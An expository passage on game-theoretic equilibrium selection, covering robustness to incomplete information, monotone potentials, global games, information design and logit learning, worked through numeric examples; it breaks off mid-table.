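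All 0 and all 1 are equilibria of both games. Oyama (2015) points out in *Generalized Belief Operator and the Impact of Small Probability Events* that the running total is an exact potential when the players are identical, and it equals 0 when nobody has switched. In game A every running total is negative, so all 0 maximises the potential and is robust. In game B the last total is positive, so all 1 maximises the potential and all 0 is not robust.

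The p-dominance test cannot settle game A. A player who thinks that the other two will either both choose 0 or both choose 1 will choose 0 only if the first case has a probability of at least 1/2, and three thresholds of 1/2 add up to more than 1. The test considers only whether all the others stick to the profile, whereas the running total also counts the second player's loss, which makes it harder for action 1 to spread.

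When players differ, the total depends on the order in which they switch. *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives the general condition, which is that some choice of weights makes the weighted total negative for every group of players and every order in which they could switch. A group's monotone potential can then be the largest total among the orders in which that group could form.

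### Why negative totals protect a profile

Oyama's proof takes an elaboration in which every unusual type is committed to 1, which is the worst case for all 0. Everyone starts at 0, and the committed types switch to 1. The players then take turns switching their normal types to 1 whenever those types expect to gain, given which types of the other players have already switched. Because the game is supermodular, later switches can only make 1 more attractive, so no type wants to return to 0. The process leads to the equilibrium in which players choose 1 least often.

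Every normal type that switches expects a positive gain at that moment. The sum of these expected gains, weighted by the types' probabilities, cannot be negative, and it is zero only if no normal type switches.

The same sum can be calculated separately for each combination of types. In game A, if all three players are normal, they switch one after another, and their gains total −2 after one switch, −3 after two and −1 after three. A combination in which any of them switch therefore contributes at most −1 times its probability. If some players are committed, they switch first and their gains do not count. The normal players' gains then total at most 2, when a normal player switches after two committed ones.

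Let x be the probability that all three players are normal and at least one of them switches, and let ε be the probability that someone is committed. Then

0 ≤ −x + 2ε,

so x is at most 2ε. Adding the cases with a committed player, the probability that anyone chooses 1 is at most 3ε. If ε is 0.01, all three players choose 0 at least 97 per cent of the time, however the elaboration arranges their types.

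When players differ, the proof multiplies each player's gain by that player's weight and replaces the product with the change in v. An inequality is enough for this step because the proof only needs to show that the gains are not too large. For a p-dominant equilibrium, the calculation gives exactly Kajii and Morris's bound.

### An elaboration in which nobody chooses 0

In game B the argument fails because the third running total is positive. Oyama and Takahashi showed that in such a case some elaborations with arbitrarily small ε eliminate the all 0 profile.

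Suppose an organiser puts the three players in a random order, with each place equally likely, and tells each in turn to switch to 1. A player told to switch does not know their place in the order and expects only those before them to have switched. In game B, the expected gain from switching is (−2 − 1 + 4)/3 = 1/3, so every player is willing to switch. Game B therefore satisfies sequential obedience, the condition that every player is willing to switch when told. In game A, the expected gain is −1/3, so the players would refuse.

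For any two-action game, either all 0 has a strict monotone potential, meaning one that satisfies the inequality above for every player, or some random order of some players meets sequential obedience, but not both. A strict monotone potential makes the weighted total of the players' gains negative for every order, so the average over orders is also negative. But under sequential obedience each player's average gain is zero or more, so the sum of these averages with positive weights cannot be negative. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, implies that at least one of the two conditions holds.

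The random order then becomes the players' private information. Chance draws a whole number m, starting from 0, with probability η(1 − η)ᵐ for some small η, and separately puts the players in a random order. The player in place r sees only the number m + r. Players who see 1 or 2 are committed to action 1, and everyone else is normal. A player who sees the number 3 must be in one of three situations:

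| Place in the order | Value of m | Others who saw a lower number | Gain from 1 if only they choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When η is small, the three situations are almost equally likely. Everyone who saw a number below 3 is committed to 1, so a player who sees 3 expects to gain about 1/3 by choosing 1, even if everyone who saw a higher number chooses 0. If some of them choose 1, the gain can only be larger, so the player chooses 1. The same calculation then applies to a player who sees 4, since everyone with a lower number chooses 1, and to each higher number in turn.

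With η = 0.005, all three players are normal with probability 0.995², or just over 99 per cent, but nobody chooses 0 in any equilibrium. The same elaboration does not have this effect in game A, where a player who sees 3 expects to lose about 1/3 by switching if those with higher numbers stay at 0. The chain that drove the hunters to Hare works the same way with two players. In *Robustness and Information Design*, Oyama (2023) compares the robustness question to a contest with an adversary who designs the players' information to keep them away from the predicted profile.

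The equivalence also lets us show that a game has no robust pure equilibrium. In another of Morris and Ui's examples, three players choose between A and B. They get 6, 1 and 1 if all choose A, 2 each if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. Oyama shows that in games of this form, all A is robust only if every pair of players has a higher product of payoffs at all A than at all B. With two players, this is the ordinary test for risk dominance.

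Players 1 and 2 pass the test for all A, since 6 × 1 is more than 2 × 2, but players 2 and 3 fail it, since 1 × 1 is less than 4. The test for all B reverses every inequality, so players 1 and 2 fail it. An elaboration can therefore upset either equilibrium by starting with the pair that is easiest to move away from it. The game still has no monotone potential after small changes in the payoffs.

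### Ties and other definitions of robustness

Genericity matters because the elaboration has to give players a strict reason to switch. If all payoffs are constant, for example, sequential obedience holds trivially, but every profile is robust because no player has a reason to leave it. *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) handles such ties by returning to a slightly weaker definition of a monotone potential, which ignores players who could never gain by leaving the profile. With this definition, the equivalence holds in every two-action supermodular game for the two extreme profiles, all 0 and all 1.

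Their proof needed a new elaboration. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if both players choose 1, and every other payoff, including all of player 2's, is 0. No order of switching gives both players a strict incentive, so the earlier construction does not work. Oyama and Takahashi added rare draws in which one player sees a high number while all the others are committed to 1. Player 1 can never rule out such a draw and therefore strictly prefers 1, so all 0 is not robust.

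The equivalence can fail for profiles between the two extremes. In one counterexample, player 3 always gets a payoff of 0. If player 3 chooses 0, players 1 and 2 get 2 each when they both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If player 3 chooses 1, players 1 and 2 get 1 each when their actions match, and nothing otherwise.

The profile (0, 0, 1) is robust but does not maximise any monotone potential. When player 3 chooses 1, the first two players have equally strong reasons to coordinate on 0 and on 1, so the inequalities require v to be at least as high at (1, 1, 1) as at (0, 0, 1). The profile survives because player 3 is indifferent and can choose 0 with a small probability in equilibrium, which is enough to give the other two a stronger reason to coordinate on 0 than on 1.

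Two other definitions of robustness avoid such exceptions. Strict robustness, from Morris and colleagues, also requires the equilibrium to survive when normal types know their payoffs only approximately. Approximate robustness, which Haimanko and Kajii introduced in 2016, lets players in the elaboration choose actions that are almost optimal. For example, if the third gain in game A is changed to 3, the running totals are −2, −3 and 0, so all 0 and all 1 tie for the highest potential. Neither is robust or strictly robust, but both are approximately robust because a tiny change in payoffs would make either the only maximiser.

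In two-action supermodular games, a profile is strictly robust if and only if it maximises a strict monotone potential, and approximately robust if and only if it maximises a strict monotone potential in games with payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones. Both results hold for every profile, even when payoffs tie. If payoffs are constant, every profile is therefore approximately robust and none is strictly robust. Morris and colleagues noted in a later addendum that Oury and Tercieux had proposed a weaker form of strict robustness in 2007, in which normal types are certain that their payoffs are close to the original ones. The two forms are equivalent when players have two actions, but nobody knows whether they always are.

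In supermodular games with more than two actions, a strict monotone potential is still sufficient for strict robustness. A unique maximiser of a weighted potential in a supermodular game therefore survives both small payoff errors and rare unusual types. It is still an open question whether a robust profile must maximise a monotone potential, even for symmetric games with two players and three actions.

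### Iterated and nested potentials

Even where monotone potentials exist, they can be hard to find. Oyama and Tercieux (2009), in *Iterated Potential and Robustness of Equilibria*, look for them in stages. First, a monotone potential picks out a range of consecutive actions for each player. The analyst discards the other actions, looks for a monotone potential of the smaller game, and repeats this until one profile is left. If the game or the functions used along the way are supermodular, that profile is robust and also stable in a model where forward-looking players adjust their actions gradually.

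Rare types in an elaboration may still choose the discarded actions, so the bounds on incentives in later stages must hold even for players who give those actions a small probability. Oyama and Tercieux found a game in which iteration with local potentials selects an equilibrium, although no single local potential does. It's less clear whether iteration adds anything to monotone potentials in general.

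*Nested potentials and robust equilibria* (Uno 2011) constructs a potential by merging players, rather than by removing actions as iterated potentials do. A group of players can be merged into a single representative agent if some payoff function for that agent leads to choices that are best responses for each member, whatever the member believes about everyone else. The representatives then play a smaller game, in which groups of them may also be merged. If the process ends with one agent, that agent's payoff function is a nested potential, and its unique maximiser is robust to canonical elaborations.

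In Uno's example, three players have three actions each, and players 1 and 2 always receive the same payoff. With player 1's action fixed, players 2 and 3 can take turns switching to best responses and return to where they started after four switches. Because of this cycle, no single function can describe all three players' best responses. If players 1 and 2 merge, they can change both their actions at once, and their best response to either of player 3's actions in the cycle is a pair of actions outside it. A single function does describe best responses in the merged game, and it is maximised at the profile in which all three players get 5. Uno left open whether every nested potential maximiser also maximises a generalised or monotone potential.

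## Private signals and games that start with incomplete information

A robust profile survives in some equilibrium of every nearby game, but the players may settle on a different equilibrium. Global games give a stronger prediction for a specific kind of uncertainty, in which each player sees the payoffs through a slightly noisy private signal. Reasoning about the other players' signals then rules out all but one equilibrium.

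### Investing on a noisy signal

The standard example comes from Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) works through it in detail. Two players decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good the investment is. Whatever the other player does, investing is best if θ is above 1, and not investing is best if θ is below 0. These two ranges are called the dominance regions. The game has two equilibria when θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 1/4, for example, a player gains 1/4 by investing if the other does and loses 3/4 otherwise. These are a quarter of a hunter's gain and loss from choosing Stag, so the players have the same incentives as in the stag hunt.

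Now suppose that the players do not see θ. Player i sees a signal xᵢ = θ + σεᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ scales the noise. If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, a player who sees x believes that θ has mean x and that the other player's signal is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation σ√2.

Suppose σ = 0.1. A player who sees a signal below 0 does not invest, whatever the other does. A player who sees a signal of 0.1 knows this, and thinks there is a 24 per cent chance that the other player's signal is below 0. Even if the other invests at every signal above 0, investing yields 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 on average, so this player does not invest. The same calculation rules out investing at any signal up to about 0.15. Once both players know that, repeating the calculation raises this cutoff to about 0.25, then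 0.31, then 0.36.

The elimination also works downwards from the upper dominance region. Players must invest at signals above 1, then at signals above about 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64. Both sequences converge to 1/2. A player whose signal equals a shared cutoff k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, so investing yields k − 1/2 on average. The player is indifferent only if k is 1/2, so the elimination cannot stop anywhere else.

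With less noise, elimination takes more rounds but reaches the same cutoff. If θ is 1/4 and σ is tiny, both players see signals close to 1/4 and neither invests, just as the hunters take the hare. If both players see 0.4 and σ is small enough, each is almost certain that θ is above 0.2, almost certain that the other is almost certain of it, and so on for any chosen number of levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could invest in equilibrium. With private signals, neither invests after seeing 0.4, because the near-certainty holds for only finitely many levels, as in the chain that overturned Stag-Stag.

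The same method works for players with different payoffs. Let pᵢ(θ) be the lowest probability that player i must give to the other player choosing action 1 for action 1 to be best, and suppose that it falls as θ rises. Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, considers each player at the signal where that player is indifferent. If all values of θ are equally likely, the gap between the two signals depends only on the noise. Player 1 expects player 2 to be above the cutoff when the gap is on one side of a certain value, and player 2 expects the same of player 1 when the gap is on the other side. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1. Since each must equal that player's threshold, the cutoffs converge, as the noise vanishes, to the value of θ at which

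p₁(θ) + p₂(θ) = 1.

In a two-by-two game, the weighted potential of both players choosing 1 exceeds that of both choosing 0 by 1 − p₁ − p₂. Players therefore switch from one equilibrium to the other exactly where the two tie for the highest potential. Carlsson and van Damme's theorem is more general than this argument because it allows all eight payoffs to be uncertain, and the limit does not depend on the distribution of the noise.

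### Why every number of adopters is equally likely

Suppose n identical players each choose 0 or 1, and a player's gain from choosing 1 is g(m) when m of the others do. The gain rises with both m and θ. Everyone uses the same cutoff, so a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff needs to know how many of the others have higher signals.

If all values of θ are equally likely and the errors are independent draws from one distribution, a player's signal says nothing about its rank among the n signals. A signal of 0.5 is as likely to be the highest as the lowest. The number of other players with higher signals is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, and the marginal player's expected gain from choosing 1 is

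[g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n − 1)] / n.

The sum in brackets is the total gain once everyone has switched, so it equals the potential of all 1 minus the potential of all 0. The marginal player is indifferent when these two profiles have equal potential. Because the gains rise with the number of adopters, the running total may fall at first and then rise, but its highest value is at one of the two ends. A profile in which only some players switch therefore cannot have a higher potential than both all 0 and all 1.

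The average gain was −1/3 in the three-player game A and 1/3 in game B. When the noise is small, the players all choose 0 if the true value of θ gives game A, and all choose 1 if it gives game B.

The result also holds for a very large population. If the errors have cumulative distribution F, a player with error ε has a higher signal than a share F(ε) of the population, and F(ε) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever F is. Morris and Shin call this uniform belief Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

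Players can find the equilibrium action without working through the rounds of elimination. They can estimate θ from their signal, assume that every number of adopters is equally likely, and choose the best action. The assumption is wrong for most players, since someone with a signal far above the cutoff should expect nearly everyone to adopt. It still leads them to the equilibrium action, because a higher θ makes action 1 more attractive. The outcome may be bad for everyone. In the investment game, both players would gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but they invest only when it is above 1/2.

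The prior distribution of θ doesn't have to be uniform. When the noise is small, a signal leaves only a narrow range of plausible values, and any continuous prior is nearly flat over that range. But this approximation can fail if public information becomes precise at the same time. Suppose both players of the investment game also see a public signal y with standard deviation τ. If σ shrinks while τ stays fixed, the cutoff returns to 1/2. If both shrink with σ² = 4τ⁴, Morris and Shin's formula implies that for y = 1/3 the cutoff tends to about 0.7.

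In this limit the public signal no longer affects players' estimates of θ, but it still affects what they expect of each other. A player at the cutoff expects the other to have seen a slightly worse private signal, because the public signal is worse than the player's own. This difference shrinks no faster than the private noise, so the player at the cutoff thinks the other will invest with a probability of only 0.3. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.7, neither player invests, even though investing has the higher potential. If σ² stays above 4πτ⁴ as both shrink, several equilibria can reappear. Selecting the potential maximiser therefore requires private information to be much more precise than public information.

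### When the shape of the noise matters

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions. It assumes that the game is supermodular, that higher values of θ make higher actions more attractive, that payoffs change continuously with θ, and that the lowest actions are dominant when θ is low enough and the highest when θ is high enough.

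The proof compares the highest and lowest strategies that survive elimination. It shifts the lowest strategies towards lower signals by the smallest distance δ that puts them at or above the highest ones everywhere. The shifted strategies then touch the highest ones at some signal x, where a player using the highest strategies is indifferent between two actions. A player using the lowest strategies is indifferent between the same two actions at x + δ. But the player at x + δ expects actions from the others that are at least as high, and a value of θ that is higher by δ. If δ were positive, that player would strictly prefer the higher action, which contradicts the indifference. So δ is zero, and the highest and lowest strategies coincide.

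For a given noise distribution, only one strategy profile survives in the limit, but a different distribution may lead to a different profile. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that in supermodular games the surviving profile depends only on the noise distribution and the payoffs in the game of interest. The prior and the payoffs at other values of θ do not affect it, so it does not matter whether that game is near the upper or the lower dominance region.

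An example from Morris and Shin shows how a potential can make the noise irrelevant too. Three players have the same payoffs. A player who adopts gains θ if both of the others adopt, θ − 0.2 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. Players 1 and 2 have much more precise signals than player 3, so their beliefs at the cutoff are not uniform:

| Player at the cutoff | Probability that both others adopt | Probability that one does | Probability that neither does |
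|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Player 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Player 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each column adds up to 1 because, whatever the noise, one player has the highest signal, one the middle and one the lowest, and with a uniform prior all three players have the same beliefs about the order at their cutoffs. The sum of their expected gains therefore counts each possible gain exactly once and equals θ + (θ − 0.2) + (θ − 1). This is zero at θ = 0.4, which is also the cutoff with uniform beliefs. The noise changes which player is likely to be first, but with an exact potential the players' gains have the same total in every order.

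Without a potential, the total can depend on the order in which players adopt. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study three players in a circle, where 1 comes before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1. Suppose that adopting costs a player 2.5. The benefit is 0 if neither of the other players has adopted, 1 if only the player before has, 4 if only the player after has, and 5 if both have.

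| Order of adoption | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Third player's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the order of the signals under the noise, from highest to lowest, is always 3, 2, 1 or a rotation of it, a player at a common cutoff expects to gain 0.5 from adopting, and everyone adopts. If the order is always 1, 2, 3 or a rotation of it, the same player expects to lose 0.5, and nobody adopts. Both kinds of noise can be arbitrarily small, so knowing that the signals are accurate isn't enough to predict the outcome.

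Morris and colleagues proved that, in two-action supermodular games, a profile is selected under every noise distribution if and only if it maximises a strict monotone potential. The same condition characterises strict robustness. A profile is selected under at least one noise distribution if and only if it satisfies strict sequential obedience in both directions, meaning that the players who choose 1 are willing to switch to 1 in some random order, and the players who choose 0 are willing to switch to 0 in some random order. In the circle, both equilibria satisfy this second condition, but neither maximises a strict monotone potential.

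For games with more than two actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found a sufficient condition based on local potentials, which track only steps between neighbouring actions. For each step away from the profile being tested, the change in the local potential must be at least the player's gain times a positive factor, which may differ between steps. If each further step up is worth less to the player than the one before, a local potential maximiser is selected whatever the noise. This covers the three-action game in which the local potential was highest at (2, 2). With accurate private signals, its players would end up at that profile, although both would get more at (1, 1).

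For some small supermodular games, the number of players and actions is enough to show that the noise never matters. Basteck and colleagues list these games: symmetric two-action games with any number of players, symmetric two-player games with three actions, and two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Counterexamples exist for symmetric games with two players and four actions or three players and three actions, and for asymmetric games with two players and three actions or three players and two actions. In one application, a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose signals are more precise.

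Basteck and colleagues also showed that larger games can inherit noise independence from smaller ones. In their example, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. Each can keep 1 unit of cash or lend it without security. An unsecured loan pays back 2 if all three lend, 2/3 if two do and nothing if only one does. The firm may also offer secured loans, which pay less if the project succeeds and more if it fails. The table gives a lender's gain from switching from one option to another when the other two lenders choose between the same two options.

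| Change | Neither other lender has made it | One has | Both have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cash to an unsecured loan | −1 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| From cash to a secured loan | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| From a secured to an unsecured loan | −2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If the firm offers only unsecured loans, the total is negative and nobody lends. If it offers both, the lenders prefer secured loans to cash and unsecured loans to secured ones, so all three lend without security. The secured option changes the outcome even though no lender chooses it. Each comparison is a symmetric two-action game with its own potential, so the result holds for all noise distributions, although the distribution can affect the outcome in other games of this size.

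A robust equilibrium is selected whatever the noise, provided the global game has a unique limit. Players whose signals are close to the true θ are like the normal types of an elaboration, and the rest are like the unusual types. But in some games the noise-independent selection is not robust. Global games cover fewer kinds of uncertainty than robustness does, so more profiles can survive all of them.

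### When the analyst's model already has private information

So far the analyst's model has been a game with known payoffs, and private information has appeared only in small departures from it. Many economic models include private information from the start. Morris and Ui ask which predictions of such a model still hold when the analyst's description of the players' information is only approximately correct.

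In the main example, two players choose α or β. The state is θ₁ or θ₂ with equal probability, and neither player has any information about which. In θ₁ each player gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, and in θ₂ each gets 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. Because the players' payoffs are always equal, the common payoff is a potential in each state.

If the players choose independently, each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever they do. Every pair of strategies is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium with an expected potential of 1/2. All of these equilibria maximise the expected potential among strategy pairs, but none is robust.

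To show this, Morris and Ui add a rare state θ₀, in which α is dominant for player 1 and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. A whole number n is drawn with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. The state is θ₀ if n is 0, θ₁ if n is odd, and θ₂ if n is even and positive. Each player learns only that n is one of two neighbouring numbers, except that player 1 can tell when it is 0.

| n | State | Player 1 learns that n is | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 learns that n is | Player 2 chooses |
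|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ₀ | 0 | α | 0 or 1 | β |
| 1 | θ₁ | 1 or 2 | β | 0 or 1 | β |
| 2 | θ₂ | 1 or 2 | β | 2 or 3 | α |
| 3 | θ₁ | 3 or 4 | α | 2 or 3 | α |
| 4 | θ₂ | 3 or 4 | α | 4 or 5 | β |

As in the hunters' chain, the lower of the two numbers is always slightly more likely. When player 2 learns that n is 0 or 1, the more likely number is 0, where player 1 chooses α, so player 2 chooses β. When player 1 learns that n is 1 or 2, the more likely number is 1, where the players want to match, so player 1 also chooses β. When player 2 learns that n is 2 or 3, the more likely number is 2, where the players want to differ, so player 2 chooses α. The pattern repeats every four numbers, and no other equilibrium exists.

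When ε is small, almost every type still thinks θ₁ and θ₂ are about equally likely, as in the analyst's model. Yet the players now coordinate perfectly in both states and get 1 instead of 1/2. The joint probabilities approach the following values:

| Actions | Probability with θ₁ | Probability with θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α, α | 1/4 | 0 |
| β, β | 1/4 | 0 |
| α, β | 0 | 1/4 |
| β, α | 0 | 1/4 |

A mediator who knows the state can produce this table, although no pair of independent strategies can. In θ₁ the mediator recommends α to both players or β to both, with equal probability. In θ₂ the mediator recommends α to one player, chosen at random, and β to the other. Each player hears α half the time in either state, so neither learns anything about the state from their own recommendation. Both are willing to obey, since obeying always earns them 1.

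This is a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium. In general, a mediator's rule gives the probability of each action profile for every combination of types and state. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no type of any player can gain by disobeying. It is belief-invariant if the probability that a player receives each recommendation depends only on that player's type, so that the player learns nothing new from the recommendation about the state or the other players' types. Every Bayes Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions.

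The model does not require a real mediator. Two types can have the same beliefs about the state, about others' beliefs, and so on, yet differ in a private observation that is correlated with what other players observe. An analyst who knows all these beliefs may still not know about the correlation. Morris and Ui build on a theorem by Qingmin Liu, which implies that the belief-invariant equilibria of the model are exactly the outcomes that Bayes Nash equilibria can produce once such correlated observations are allowed.

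Morris and Ui allow a nearby game to include extra private signals, small errors in beliefs, and rare types with different payoffs. They call a set of belief-invariant equilibria robust if every close enough game has a belief-invariant equilibrium near some member of the set. Their main theorem assumes that no two types in the analyst's model have identical beliefs at every level. If the model also has a potential in each state, the set of belief-invariant equilibria that maximise the expected potential is robust. A version with generalised potentials covers more games.

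The proof adapts the expected-potential argument. Normal types follow the joint recommendations that maximise the expected potential, given how the unusual types behave, and the unusual types choose best responses. A fixed-point theorem shows that these two conditions can hold together, so the unusual types do not need dominant actions. In the limit, as the nearby games approach the model, the expected potential in these equilibria cannot be below its maximum in the model, so behaviour must approach the maximising set. In the two-state example, the rule in the table above is the only one with an expected potential of 1, so it is robust.

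In a game with known payoffs, this kind of robustness is weaker than Kajii and Morris's, because the equilibrium in the nearby game may be correlated. Morris and Ui need the weaker version because, in the two-state example, the analyst's own model counts as a nearby game and none of its Bayes Nash equilibria is close to the table.

### Supermodular games without dominance regions

Hidden correlation matters in the two-state example because the players sometimes want to match and sometimes want to differ. In a supermodular game, a higher action by one player never makes the others want lower actions. Morris and Ui show that if such a game has a potential, any maximising rule can be replaced by one without correlation. If every type always plays the highest action that the rule ever recommends to it, the resulting strategies also maximise the expected potential. The same is true if every type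 plays its lowest recommended action. If only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises the expected potential, the highest and lowest recommendations must coincide, and that equilibrium is robust.

This gives a version of the global game result that does not need dominance regions. Consider the investment game with θ = 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Player 1 learns whether n is 0, 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and so on, while player 2 learns whether it is 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on. Since θ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, neither action is ever dominant. Elimination cannot start, and the game has three pure equilibria:

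| Equilibrium | Expected potential |
|---|---|
| Both always invest | 0.47 |
| Neither ever invests | 0.53 |
| Both invest if n is 5 or less, and neither does if n is 7 or more | 0.71 |

In the third equilibrium, player 1 invests when n is 6 and player 2 does not. The value of θ is 0.53 when n is 5 and 0.43 when n is 7, so in every other state the players follow the risk-dominant equilibrium, as they would in a global game. The third equilibrium is the only maximiser, so it is robust. This makes it safe to predict despite small errors about information, but it doesn't explain how the players would come to choose it. The other two remain equilibria of the model, though dominance regions would have eliminated them.

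### Choosing information for the worst equilibrium

A designer who controls what the players learn can use these chains of beliefs deliberately. Suppose the designer wants as many players as possible to choose action 1, but expects them to settle on the equilibrium in which the fewest do. The players might be willing to ignore the designer's recommendations together, so it is not enough that they are also willing to obey them.

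In a 2024 paper, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi studied this problem for two-action supermodular games. They report that any outcome that is the only equilibrium under some information must satisfy both a version of sequential obedience that averages over the states and the reverse of that condition. The converse holds if each action is dominant in some state. To guarantee adoption even in the worst equilibrium, the designer needs only the averaged version of sequential obedience and a state in which adopting is dominant.

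The potential makes the condition easier to check. Suppose three identical players face a good or bad state, which only the designer can see.

| State | Probability | Gain if no others adopt | Gain if one does | Gain if both do | Potential of all 1 minus all 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Bad | 3/4 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

If the designer could count on the best equilibrium, everyone would adopt in both states, since a player gains from adopting whenever both of the others do. In the worst equilibrium, a public announcement works only if a player would adopt even if no one else did, which requires the probability of the good state to be above 3/4 after the announcement. The designer can therefore make the announcement whenever the state is good and occasionally when it is bad, but the overall probability that everyone adopts is below 1/3.

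The designer does better with private information. As in the chain that eliminated all 0 from game B, the designer can put the players in a random order and give each a number that doesn't reveal their place in it. Players with the lowest numbers learn that the state is good and adopt regardless of what the others do. Each player with a higher number then expects those with lower numbers to adopt, and is willing to adopt too if the average gain over the possible places and states is positive.

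Adding up the players' gains gives the change in potential, whatever order the designer uses. If everyone adopts in the good state and also in the bad state with total probability x, the condition requires

(1/4) × 6 − 4x ≥ 0,

so x can be at most 3/8. The designer can get everyone to adopt with a probability as close as desired to 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, nearly twice what a public announcement achieves. No cleverer ordering can raise this limit, because the potential fixes the total gain. Persuading only some of the players in the bad state would not help either. The potential there falls by 3 with one adopter, 5 with two and 4 with three, so the cost per adopter is lowest when all three adopt together.

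## Logit learning and the long-run frequency of each outcome

The arguments based on doubts about payoffs and on private signals concern people who play once and reason about one another's beliefs. In models of learning, players only need to respond to what the others are doing now. Lawrence Blume proposed one such model in 1993, in which players are arranged on a lattice and interact with their neighbours. In any game with an exact potential, the potential alone determines how often this process visits each profile.

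### The logit rule

In each period, chance picks one player to revise, and everyone else keeps their current action. If the others are playing a₋ᵢ, player i chooses action aᵢ with probability

exp(βuᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(βuᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The number β is the precision. When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, the player almost always chooses a best response. Mistakes become rarer the more they cost.

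When a hunter's partner in the stag hunt is currently hunting stag, Stag yields a payoff of 4 and Hare yields 3, so with β = 1 the hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.73. When the partner is hunting hare, Stag yields 0, and the hunter chooses Hare with probability 0.95.

Each hunter needs to know only their own payoffs and what the other is doing. In *Population Games* (1995), Blume mentions experimentation and changing preferences as possible sources of the randomness, but considers limited rationality the most important. Blume justifies letting players revise one at a time by noting that if each player's chances to revise arrive at random moments in continuous time, the probability that two arrive at the same instant is zero.

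### Deriving the long-run distribution

Since every action always has a positive probability, the process can get from any profile to any other. The shares of time it spends at each profile therefore converge to the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. We write π(a) for the long-run probability of profile a.

One way to find this distribution is to look for probabilities at which every move between two profiles is as frequent as the move back, a property called detailed balance. Probabilities that satisfy it stay the same from one period to the next, so they must be the long-run distribution.

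Take two profiles, a and a′, that differ only in player i's action. With n players, chance picks player i with probability 1/n. Write Z for the sum in the logit rule. It is the same for the move there and the move back, because the other players' actions are the same. Detailed balance then requires

π(a) × (1/n) × exp(βuᵢ(a′))/Z = π(a′) × (1/n) × exp(βuᵢ(a))/Z.

After cancelling 1/n and Z, and replacing player i's gain with the change in potential,

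π(a′)/π(a) = exp(β[uᵢ(a′) − uᵢ(a)]) = exp(β[P(a′) − P(a)]).

The long-run probability of each profile is therefore proportional to exp(βP(a)). Profiles that differ in more than one action need no separate check, because the process never moves directly between them.

In the stag hunt, the potential is 3 at Hare-Hare, 1 at Stag-Stag and 0 at the other two profiles, which gives these long-run probabilities:

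| Precision | Hare-Hare | Stag-Stag | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| β = 3 | 0.997 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

Hare-Hare is exp(2β) times as likely as Stag-Stag, because their potentials differ by 2. In general, the probability of a unique potential maximiser approaches 1 as β grows, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

Blume showed that logit learning satisfies detailed balance if and only if the game has a potential. Under detailed balance, the ratios of long-run probabilities around any closed loop of switches must multiply to 1, so the movers' gains must add up to zero, which is also the condition for a potential to exist. If the gains around some loop have a positive sum, the players travel round it more often in one direction than in the other. A long-run distribution still exists, but it can no longer be found by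 adding up gains along a path.

The precision β needed for a clear prediction depends on how many other profiles there are. Suppose ten people each get 2 if all choose the first of two actions, 1 if all choose the second, and 0 otherwise. At β = 1 the maximiser, in which all choose the first action, has a long-run probability below 1 per cent, because there are 1,022 profiles in which the players don't all choose the same action. At β = 5 its probability is 95 per cent.

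The same distribution can arise when players compare fewer options. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) studies the Metropolis rule, in which a revising player picks one action at random and compares it with the current one. The player switches if the new action is at least as good, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−β × loss). The chance of moving from one action to another, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp(β × gain), as under the logit rule, so the long-run probabilities are the same. The paths that lead to the maximiser can still differ under the two rules.

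### Players with unequal stakes

A weighted potential is not enough for this result. In the following game, one player loses 10 by deviating from (A,A) and the other loses 1, while each player loses 2 by deviating from (B,B).

| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
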